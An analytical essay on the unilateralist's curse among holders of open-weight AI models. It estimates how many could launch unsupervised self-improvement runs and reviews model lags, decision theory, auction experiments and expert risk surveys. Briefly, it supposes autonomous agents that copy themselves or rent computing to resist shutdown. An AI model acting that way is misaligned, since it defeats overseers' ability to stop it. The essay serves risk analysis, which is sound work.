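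The outcome also depends on the holder's precautions, such as isolating the machines from the internet. A self-improvement run is therefore an example of the unilateralist's curse only if a modest amount of computing can produce a model dangerous enough to affect everyone.

Releasing an autonomous agent takes fewer resources, because the holder only has to run a model, not improve it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, but others run on a personal device. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a hobbyist can release an agent about as capable as the previous year's best models.

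Somebody can usually stop such an agent by switching off the machine or closing the rented account. That would change if the agent could copy itself to other computers or earn enough to rent its own. Huge numbers of people can already launch such an agent, but doing so becomes irreversible only when models can keep themselves running despite efforts to stop them.

### Harm that takes several holders

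Some harm is beyond any single holder. A training run may cost so much that several holders would have to pool their chips, or a dangerous method may have parts that different people know. If at least k of the N holders must approve before the step can happen, the probability that it goes ahead becomes

P = 1 − Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where p is again the chance that one holder wrongly approves and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of N. With k = 1 this is the formula of Bostrom and colleagues. The table gives the results for 5,000 holders with independent, normally distributed errors.

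| True value V\* | One holder is enough | Ten holders are needed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 99.9% | about 15% |
| −3.5 | 69% | under one in a million |

At least one of the 5,000 holders nearly always approves of an initiative worth −3, but at least ten seldom do. Requiring ten approvals therefore works like a sharp cut-off. It gives no protection against an initiative worth −2.5 and almost complete protection against one worth −3.5. The value at which an initiative has a 50% chance of going ahead moves from −3.6 when one approval is enough to −2.9 when ten are required.

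Shared errors weaken the protection, because a common overestimate makes many holders approve at once. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, needing ten holders lowers the chance at −3 from 41% to about 12%. This cuts the chance by a factor of three to four, compared with almost seven when the errors are independent. The formula leaves out that holders who favour a project can look for one another online and persuade others to join.

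If a run needs ten holders only because it costs ten times what each can spend, a tenfold fall in its price removes the protection of needing all ten, and any one of them can then take the step alone.

### How far behind open models are

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models in early December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

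K3 was 95 days behind at release. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag is shortest at release and grows until a better open model comes out, so the average lag is somewhat longer than the lag at release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

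Other general measures show a similar lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

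The lag is longer on some skills and some kinds of test. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind in cyberattack and defence skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open models near the upper end of that range. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. One likely reason is that developers of open models prepare for the public tests or accidentally train on the questions. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

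It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On the task-length measure, Mozilla finds that open models double their performance every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch's two estimates point slightly the other way, and an earlier extrapolation failed. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measured the lag much as Raschka did and projected the trend forward. On the day he named, the best open model was still three months behind.

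All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Whether holders could do the research

Open models may lag much further behind in AI research than in benchmark scores. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that open models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to start improving themselves. Even with better models, organisations outside the leading laboratories would lack the computing power for the training and experiments that recursive self-improvement requires. According to the post, the laboratories' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is "probably widening". The post concludes that governments should stop frontier development and that this does not require a ban on open weights. At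 the start, danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

The evidence cited for the widening gap is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

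If closed laboratories now move twice as fast, a four-month lag contains eight months of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability can grow while the gap in time stays the same. But METR studied one company and did not compare its research with that of open-weight developers. METR's estimate for all developers together is lower, which might mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead. METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A widening gap is therefore plausible for internal research, but METR's figures support it only indirectly.

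They support the claim about self-improvement better. Bot Mutiny reports that even Anthropic's models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although the company's researchers described "signs of life". An open model several months behind is very unlikely to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. With a lag of four to ten months, open models would match them between November 2026 and May 2027. However, METR was judging models controlled by one company, and its judgment may not hold for models that anyone can modify.

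Computing is probably the larger obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, though some of that pays for serving customers. A holder who spends $4 million a year on computing spends about a ten-thousandth as much. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives the same rough ratio between the computing that members of the public use to run AI and the computing that AI companies use to run it.

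Cotra uses a simple model of research that shows how much this matters. Labour and computing for experiments are equally important in it, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

pace ∝ √(labour × experiment computing).

Suppose a holder had as much research labour as Anthropic, thanks to a good open model, but only a ten-thousandth of the computing power for experiments. The holder would make discoveries at a hundredth of Anthropic's pace, so a year of its work would match less than four days of Anthropic's. But AI labour also needs computing power, and if the holder had only a ten-thousandth of the labour too, its year would match about 53 minutes of Anthropic's work.

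Cotra applies the model to a laboratory that becomes several times faster, and it may not hold across a factor of 10,000. A holder can also copy whatever others publish. More importantly, a run is dangerous if it ever reaches a dangerous level of capability, even if it lags behind Anthropic, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At that rate, work that costs $4 million today would cost about $300,000 in a year and $24,000 in two.

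The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. The 13-fold figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and it covers the cost of running models, not of training them or doing experiments. As models become cheaper to run, a holder gets more research labour for the same money, but the cost of experiments may fall much more slowly.

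Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the trend makes open models less of a threat than they appear, since frontier models are getting cheaper too. That is a good point about competition between companies, but it does not lessen the curse, which depends on whether a holder can afford a dangerous capability, not on whether a laboratory has a better one.

### How many holders remain

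These limits let us estimate N in stages, each with fewer people than the last. The right-hand column contains guesses, because even the order of magnitude is uncertain at most stages.

| Group | Evidence on its size | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Holders who have downloaded the weights | Download counters, which count files and not people | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Holders who could run the largest models, on their own or rented chips | Hardware costs, but no count | 5,000 to 100,000 |
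| Holders who could also spend $4 million a year on experiments | None | 200 to 2,000 |
| Holders who would also seriously consider an unsupervised self-improvement run | None | 5 to 100 |

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people hold a model, even where a site displays them, because one company's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times and many people get their copies elsewhere. Counting the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face doesn't give the number of people either, since one person can upload a hundred versions.

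The second stage depends on memory. At four bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit on eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so a suitable server costs several hundred thousand. Few individuals would buy one, but many could afford to rent one for a day, which would cost about $770 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. Counting only the people who own the hardware would therefore give a number that is much too low.

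A cloud provider that rents out chips can also cut a customer off, though it may not know what the customer runs on them. Other companies run open models on their own servers and sell access to them. Their customers can set agents to work without any hardware of their own, but the host has the same control over them as a closed laboratory has over its customers. These customers are not holders, but they add to the number of people who could start a research loop.

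At the third stage, far fewer holders could carry out a self-improvement run. But thousands could still afford a small project like the agents' research at Anthropic, which cost about $18,000 in computing, and some of them might find a method worth publishing.

The last stage has to count everyone who would seriously consider the run, including those who would decide against it. The formula already accounts for people deciding against it, so counting only those who want to go ahead would factor in that decision twice.

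If 5 to 100 holders can afford a run worth −3, the chance that at least one starts it is between 0.7% and 13%. 5,000 or more holders might be able to publish an advance of the same value, and the chance that at least one does is at least 99.9%. These figures assume that holders estimate value correctly on average, but people who spend millions on AI research are probably more optimistic about it than most. If they overestimate the run's value by one unit on average, the chance that at least one starts it rises to between 11% and 90%. A small number of holders is therefore reassuring only if they don't overestimate the run's value.

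The number will also grow as costs fall. If there are ten times as many organisations with a tenth of the budget, a 13-fold fall in the cost of the run would bring in roughly 13 times as many holders. The group would grow to between 65 and 1,300, and with unbiased errors the chance would rise to between 8% and 83%. The fall might take one year if the cost of experiments drops as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, and several years if it doesn't. A published method that needs a tenth of the computing could bring it about much sooner, because it would lower the cost for everyone at once.

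### Which near-ties are possible

Models already have similar public benchmark scores, with open ones typically two to six months behind at release, but this doesn't mean the people using them are as closely matched. The gap between models may stay small as they become able to automate research, although none of the benchmarks here measures AI research as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. With a lag of four to ten months, open-weight models would reach that point between April and October 2028, or later if the laboratories kept their best models private for a while.

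A near-tie in the pace of research is much less likely. A holder with the same model as Anthropic but a ten-thousandth of its computing power would be well behind, and the laboratories have better models than the ones they sell. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that open-weight developers would struggle to match.

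The evidence does not rule out holders reaching a particular dangerous capability soon after the laboratories do. Whether they could depends on how much computing the capability needs, which nobody knows for self-improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the closed frontier's lead of about six months would give the laboratories time to warn everyone and prepare. But if the 13-fold trend continued, the price of running the capability would fall by nearly three quarters in those six months, so more people could afford it by the time the weights came out.

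## Would thoughtful holders correct for the curse by themselves?

The actors in these calculations simply follow their own estimates. A more thoughtful holder would notice that thousands of others could have taken the same step, and would wonder why none has. In theory, this reasoning can remove much of the curse even if the holders never speak to one another, but in experiments most people give it too little weight.

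### Judging a step as if everyone else had declined

Suppose a holder has found a cheaper way to train powerful models and is deciding whether to publish it. The decision matters only if nobody else will publish the method, so the holder should assume that nobody else will and ask what publishing would be worth in that case. If everyone else has considered publishing and decided against it, the holder's own estimate of its value is probably too high.

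Bostrom and colleagues take this reasoning from auctions, where economists call it bid shading. A rational bidder asks what the object is likely to be worth if their bid wins, which is less than their first estimate, and lowers the bid to match. A rational unilateralist likewise asks what the initiative is worth if their estimate is the highest.

They calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case. The true values of initiatives follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one, and so do the errors in the actors' estimates. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, for an estimate of at least 1. The best threshold T is the one that satisfies

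E(V\* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T) = 0.

In words, an actor whose estimate is exactly T, and who assumes that everyone else's is lower, expects the initiative to be worth nothing.

With a threshold of 1, four actors go ahead with an initiative worth −1 only 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% for four naive actors. But they also miss an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, which four naive actors almost never do. One person deciding alone is wrong 15.9% of the time whether the initiative is worth −1 or +1, so four careful actors do better than one.

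For 5,000 actors, the same equation gives a threshold of about 3.7. Somebody then almost always goes ahead with an initiative worth +1, because at least one of the 5,000 estimates is nearly certain to be above the threshold. For an initiative worth −1, the chance that any estimate is that high is below 1%. This result depends on errors having thin tails. If a few people make enormous mistakes, a very high estimate is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of a very good initiative, and no threshold separates good initiatives from bad ones as reliably.

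Actors who could talk to one another might not need thresholds. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree, so no one would remain more optimistic than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people start from the same beliefs, and thousands of strangers can't easily learn one another's conclusions. Actors can set thresholds without talking, but each has to know how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people have limited ability to calculate and that the value of a real initiative seldom fits on a single scale, and they conclude that using thresholds may typically be infeasible.

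### What happens when everyone reasons this way

A holder who reasons this way also has to consider that the others may be doing the same. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out the consequences by applying an analysis of juries that the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 1998.

An initiative is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each of n actors receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and all of them want the best outcome for everyone. They prefer the initiative to go ahead if the probability that it is good exceeds q, the required confidence. If acting on a bad initiative is as harmful as missing a good one, q is 0.5, and if acting on a bad one is worse, q is higher.

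Suppose that all of them simply follow their own signals. An actor with a good signal is decisive only if the other n − 1 all received bad ones. The probability that the initiative is good is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2)).

Suppose each of 15 actors follows a private signal that is right 75% of the time, and any one of them can act alone. An actor's choice changes the outcome only if the other 14 stay silent, which means that their signals were all negative. Even if the actor's own signal is positive, the chance that acting is beneficial is then about one in 1.6 million, assuming even odds beforehand, so the actor should stay silent. Following one's own signal is therefore not an equilibrium, because an actor could do better by being the only one to depart from it.

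Universal silence is an equilibrium only if the required confidence, q, is at least as high as the accuracy of a signal, which is 75% here. If everyone stays silent whatever their signal, an actor can learn nothing from the others' silence. An actor with a good signal can then trust it, is 75% confident, and should act if q is below 75%. If q is 75% or higher, naive actors would have no reason to act either.

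The solution in between is for actors to randomise. Those with a bad signal stay silent, and those with a good signal act with some probability a. If the initiative is good, each of the other actors stays silent with probability 1 − pa. If it is bad, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)a. For an actor with a good signal who assumes that everyone else is silent, the odds that the initiative is good are therefore

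p(1 − pa)^(n − 1) to (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)a)^(n − 1).

An actor will randomise only when acting and staying silent look equally good, which means that these odds have to equal q to 1 − q. With

r = [q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)]^(1/(n − 1)),

the solution is

a = (1 − r) / (p − (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, an actor with a good signal acts about 15% of the time in a group of 15, but only about once in 2,300 times in a group of 5,000. Each actor becomes more reluctant as the group grows, almost exactly enough to offset the larger number of actors, so the group's chance of error settles at a fixed level. The table gives this level for four combinations of p and q.

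| Accuracy of signals (p) | Required confidence (q) | Somebody acts on a bad initiative | Nobody acts on a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 12% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 16% | 22% |

Naive actors do much worse than the rational group with bad initiatives. If everyone follows their own signal and p is 0.75, at least one of 15 actors goes ahead with a bad initiative 98.7% of the time, and at least one of 5,000 practically always does. But even the rational group in the first row is wrong about 31% of the time on average, more often than one person following a single signal, who would be wrong 25% of the time. Raising the required confidence mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

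These results are much worse than those for 5,000 actors with bell-curve errors because no signal here can be more than 75% reliable, so nobody can have evidence strong enough to outweigh the others' silence. Careful reasoning therefore helps most when the best-informed people can tell that they are the best informed. A holder who has tested a method on a large cluster may be able to tell this, unlike thousands of holders with similar hunches.

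Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they could all follow is always an equilibrium, so careful actors would at least have no reason to abandon it. If one actor changes strategy slightly, the expected outcome changes by as much as if all n actors had each made one nth of that change. An actor therefore cannot improve the outcome by making a small change alone unless a shared change would also improve it.

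But if the best strategy involves randomising, the equilibrium is weak, because any one actor can change their probabilities without making the expected outcome worse. In the group of 15, suppose that one actor starts to act on every good signal. Wrongful action rises from 43% to 55%, missed opportunities fall from 18% to 5%, and the average error stays at 30%. If a second actor does the same, the average error rises to 33%, and with five such actors it is 42%. The first actor has no reason to hold back, because their change does no harm on balance, and the others may follow.

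### How people decide in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make this correction. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered written scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could make a risky event happen shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would further it.

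People often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes held back when going ahead seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, and people acted too often. Fear of responsibility restrained them when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high.

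A near-tie would probably weaken that restraint. Some steps would be open to thousands of holders, and a holder who expects somebody else to take the same step soon may not feel solely responsible for it. Many holders also wouldn't know how high the stakes were, since that is what they disagree about.

Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from July 2025, reproduces the game from the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player receives a private hint that points to one of the boxes. The hint's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the probability that it is right. The group has to open box B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Players decide in advance how strong a hint for B has to be before they will choose it.

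Baldava fitted a formula to the thresholds that people set. The table compares these thresholds with the equilibrium, which follows from the rules of the game. When the prize is in A, a player with threshold t wrongly chooses B with probability (1 − t)². The lower three rows give the chance that at least one player does so. For people, this chance includes the variation in thresholds that Baldava fitted.

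| | 3 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|
| People's average threshold, prize of 1 cent | 76% | 77% |
| People's average threshold, prize of $1 | 80% | 81% |
| Equilibrium threshold | 74% | 96% |
| People wrongly open B, prize of 1 cent | 21% | 95% |
| People wrongly open B, prize of $1 | 16% | 89% |
| Equilibrium players wrongly open B | 19% | 6% |

In groups of three, people set roughly the right threshold for how sure to be before acting, though they are slightly too cautious when a dollar is at stake. In groups of 40 they should demand near certainty, but they set almost the same threshold as before, and about nine in ten of the simulated players are below the equilibrium. People seem to have a sensible general idea of how sure to be, but they hardly adjust it to the number of others who could act.

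The fitted formula can't predict what thousands of people would do, because it adds 0.025 percentage points to the average threshold for each extra player and would pass 100% at about 970 players. The equilibrium threshold for 5,000 players is 99.93%. One dollar is also a poor substitute for a catastrophe, and people might become much more careful if they believed a catastrophe was possible.

### Evidence from auctions

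Auction experiments have tested the same reasoning for longer. Cox and Hayne (2002), in *Barking Up the Right Tree*, calculate the necessary correction for a common design, in which each bidder's estimate can fall anywhere within θ of the true value. To avoid an expected loss, a bidder has to bid below the estimate by at least

θ(N − 1) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of bidders. Their experiments set θ at 1,800, so the discount is 900 with three bidders and 1,350 with seven. They cite the economist Richard Thaler's point that people can go wrong in two ways. They may not see that winning is bad news about their estimate, or they may see it and still subtract too little for the number of rivals.

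Experience helps less than one might expect. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews experiments in which bidders kept overpaying despite high stakes and moderate experience, and improved only after a lot of practice. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better in the laboratory than students. The researchers who tested the managers concluded that the winner's curse would be strongest in new markets and in those where people come and go too quickly to learn. Holders of open-weight models would be in a similar position.

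In an experiment by Holt and Sherman, failing to consider what a seller's acceptance revealed led people to offer too much in one version and too little in another, so overconfidence or a taste for risk does not fully explain the error. Each buyer made one offer for a company that was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, without knowing its value. A computer played the seller and accepted any offer that at least matched the company's value to the seller. Acceptance was therefore a sign that the company might not be worth much. When the seller's value lay between 1.50 and 6.00, the rational offer was 3.00. A buyer who ignored what acceptance revealed would offer 3.56, and participants offered even more. When the value lay between 0.50 and 1.00, the rational offer was 1.00. The same neglect would lead to an offer of 0.81, and participants offered even less.

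Avery and Kagel found that bidders improved only slightly with practice. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the two numbers. In equilibrium, a bidder who sees a 1 should bid 2, because winning suggests that the other number is also low. Inexperienced bidders who saw a 1 bid about 3.8 on average, and experienced ones bid about 3.3.

Cohen and Li build a theory on the idea that people may predict others' behaviour correctly and still overlook what it reveals. In their example game, an investment has a three-in-four chance of being in a good state. An informed player knows the state and joins only if it is good. A second player, who doesn't know the state, then decides whether to join. Joining pays the second player 1 if the informed player has joined. If the informed player has stayed away, joining pays −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one.

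The informed player stays away only in the bad state, so joining is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −0.5 to the second player, who should decline. A person with the bias, whom economists call "cursed", knows that the informed player will be absent a quarter of the time but treats the absence as unrelated to the state. That person expects to lose ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 on average by joining when the informed player is absent. They therefore value joining at ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = 0.25, and join.

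A cursed holder would make the same mistake about other holders' silence. The holder might know exactly how often others hold back and still behave like a naive actor. Telling holders that most of their peers have declined would therefore be enough only if they also understood what that implied about their own estimate.

Part of the difficulty is that people reason badly about events that have not happened. Cohen and Li cite a version of the company game in which Charness and Levin replaced the seller with a card that the participant turned over. People still overbid, but they mostly stopped when the researchers presented a simplified version as an explicit choice between lotteries, so that nobody had to work out what a successful bid would mean.

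In *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, Ellis and Spiegler (2026) explain such results by supposing that people draw fewer inferences from hypothetical events than from observed ones. In a sealed auction, a bidder has to imagine winning, infer that the rivals bid less, and infer from that what they knew. In an English auction, where the price rises in the open, the bidder sees rivals drop out and only has to infer what they knew. People bid much closer to the rational amount in English auctions.

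Like bidders in a sealed auction, holders can't see each other's judgments. Someone who considers publishing a dangerous method and decides against it usually leaves no trace, so the next person doesn't learn of a decision that ought to make them more cautious.

Many holders are organisations, and a committee might catch a mistake that one person would miss. Cox and Hayne describe a review by Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer that found no general answer to whether groups do better than individuals. Groups tend to do better on problems whose solution is obvious once somebody points it out, but on matters of judgment, discussion tends to strengthen whatever most members already thought. The decisiveness argument probably falls between these two cases, because it has a correct answer that people may not find convincing when they hear it.

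Asking an AI model might not help either. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that when the 2024 model GPT-4o played the bidders in such auctions, the winners lost money on average in every version where the winner pays their own bid. Current models are far more capable and could surely work out the right discount if asked. But a holder who asks only whether an experiment is a good idea has not asked for that discount, and the model may not know how many others are considering the same experiment.

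Some evidence is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues in which individual jurors accounted for the strategic effects of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. It also cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bid impressively rationally in US federal auctions. People can evidently learn to correct for the curse, but those firms could learn from repeated bidding, unlike a holder taking a single irreversible step.

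### A few naive holders among many careful ones

Even if most holders corrected perfectly, they would remove only their own mistakes. If fifty of 5,000 holders remain naive while the rest use the right threshold of about 3.7, the chance that somebody goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 is over 99.9%, compared with under 1% if all of them use it. That is almost the same chance as if the fifty were the only holders. Promises of restraint fail for the same reason when only some holders make them.

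Careful holders can't make up for naive ones, even if they know about them. In the model where signals are right 75% of the time, everyone else should hold back when just two actors are naive. If neither naive actor has acted, both must have received bad signals, which outweigh one good signal. When the others hold back, the group acts on 44% of bad initiatives and misses 6% of good ones, for an average error of 25%, slightly better than when everyone randomises. With fifty naive actors, somebody acts on practically every bad initiative. The others should still hold back, but doing so no longer affects the outcome.

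A group with only one naive holder in a hundred would be doing much better than the groups in these experiments. In Baldava's simulation of 40 players, only a small minority are careful. Relying on individuals to correct for the curse is therefore likely to work only in a small group whose members all understand the problem, such as a handful of laboratories.

### How many others are there?

A holder also has to know how many other people are deciding. If 5,000 holders each believe there are five, they will use a threshold of about 1.1, and at least one of them will go ahead with an initiative worth −2 almost 99% of the time. If five holders believe there are 5,000, they will use a threshold of about 3.7, and 98% of the time none of them will go ahead with an initiative worth +1. Smaller mistakes matter less. If the 5,000 believe there are 500, they will use a threshold of about 3.0, and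 the chance that at least one goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 rises from under 1% to about 13%.

A rough idea of how many holders face the same decision would be enough to correct for the curse, but holders may not have even that. Perhaps 5 to 100 of them would seriously consider a large self-improvement run, and thousands might be able to publish an advance. For each step, a holder would have to decide which group applies and guess its size to within a factor of ten or so.

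Only people who considered the step and rejected it provide evidence against it, so a holder deciding how much to adjust needs to estimate their number, which is smaller than the number who could act. A holder whose idea seems original may reasonably conclude that few others have thought of it and that there is little reason to adjust. But if a hundred holders had the same idea in the same month, perhaps because they asked the same model for suggestions, each of them could wrongly reach that conclusion. Rejections by these holders would also be weaker evidence than rejections by as many independent thinkers, since the model that gave them the idea may have given them the same view of its risks.

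## How differently do people judge the risk, and what have holders done so far?

The curse depends on people disagreeing about whether a step is wise. No survey seems to have asked holders of open-weight models about a particular research run. Several have asked AI researchers and others how likely AI is to end in disaster, and their answers vary widely.

### What AI researchers expect

The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents were asked to assume that AI will at some point outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of respondents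 put it below 5%, 38% at 10% or more, and one in ten at 25% or more.

Suppose a project is worth running only if the chance of disaster is below 5%, and any of five randomly chosen respondents could run it alone, each judging by their own answer. A majority of the five would favour the project about 36% of the time, but at least one would favour it 94% of the time. With twenty respondents, at least one would almost always favour it. These figures take the answers at face value, and the question was about AI as a whole, so opinions about a single experiment could be closer together or further apart.

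The curse depends only on the most optimistic people, because pessimists cannot stop them. Someone who sees no risk will go ahead with anything that looks useful, and such people may be common. Only 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so as many as 36% may have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at exactly zero.

The survey also included three questions, each about the probability that a given cause would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw at most one of them.

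| Cause | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

In the first row, half of the respondents answered 5% or less and at least a quarter answered 19% or more. The median in the last row is twice as high as in the first, though it should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction (people could also use it to make weapons). Part of the spread therefore probably comes from the difficulty of turning a vague worry into a number. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a related study in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers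 asked the question. Someone about to spend a large sum on a research run would presumably think for longer than a survey respondent.

Researchers are just as unsure about the idea behind recursive self-improvement. In the survey, 299 of them were asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. How dangerous an unsupervised research loop could become depends largely on whether the argument is correct.

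The sample has two weaknesses. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and they answered before today's models existed.

### Newer surveys and other groups

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. They put 18 of the 24 risks they assessed above 10%.

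These figures can't be compared with the ones for extinction, because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the experts' average, not how far they disagreed. The method had the experts exchange reasons, which clears up disagreements that come from misunderstandings. Holders who decide in private have no such exchange.

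Other groups are further apart. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a question very close to the one in the first row of the table was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to who chose to attend, and also mentions small changes in the question and AI progress in the two years between the surveys.

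People who build AI are no closer to agreement. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

### Disagreeing about the danger or about how much to accept

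Suppose that the success of a project would be worth B, a catastrophe would cost L, and a holder puts the chance of catastrophe at p. Going ahead then looks worthwhile if

(1 − p)B > pL, which means that p < B / (B + L).

A holder who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as success would be good will accept up to a 17% chance of catastrophe. A holder who thinks it would be twenty times as bad will accept up to 4.8%. If both put the chance at 10%, only the first goes ahead. The second would also go ahead after lowering the estimate to 2%, so an outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether it came from a high tolerance for risk or a low estimate of it.

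The surveys measure p but not the limit, and people with similar estimates of p can act differently. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. Amodei's company builds some of the most capable models, while Bengio signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Amodei may tolerate more risk, or he may think that others would build such systems anyway, so his abstaining would avert little of the danger.

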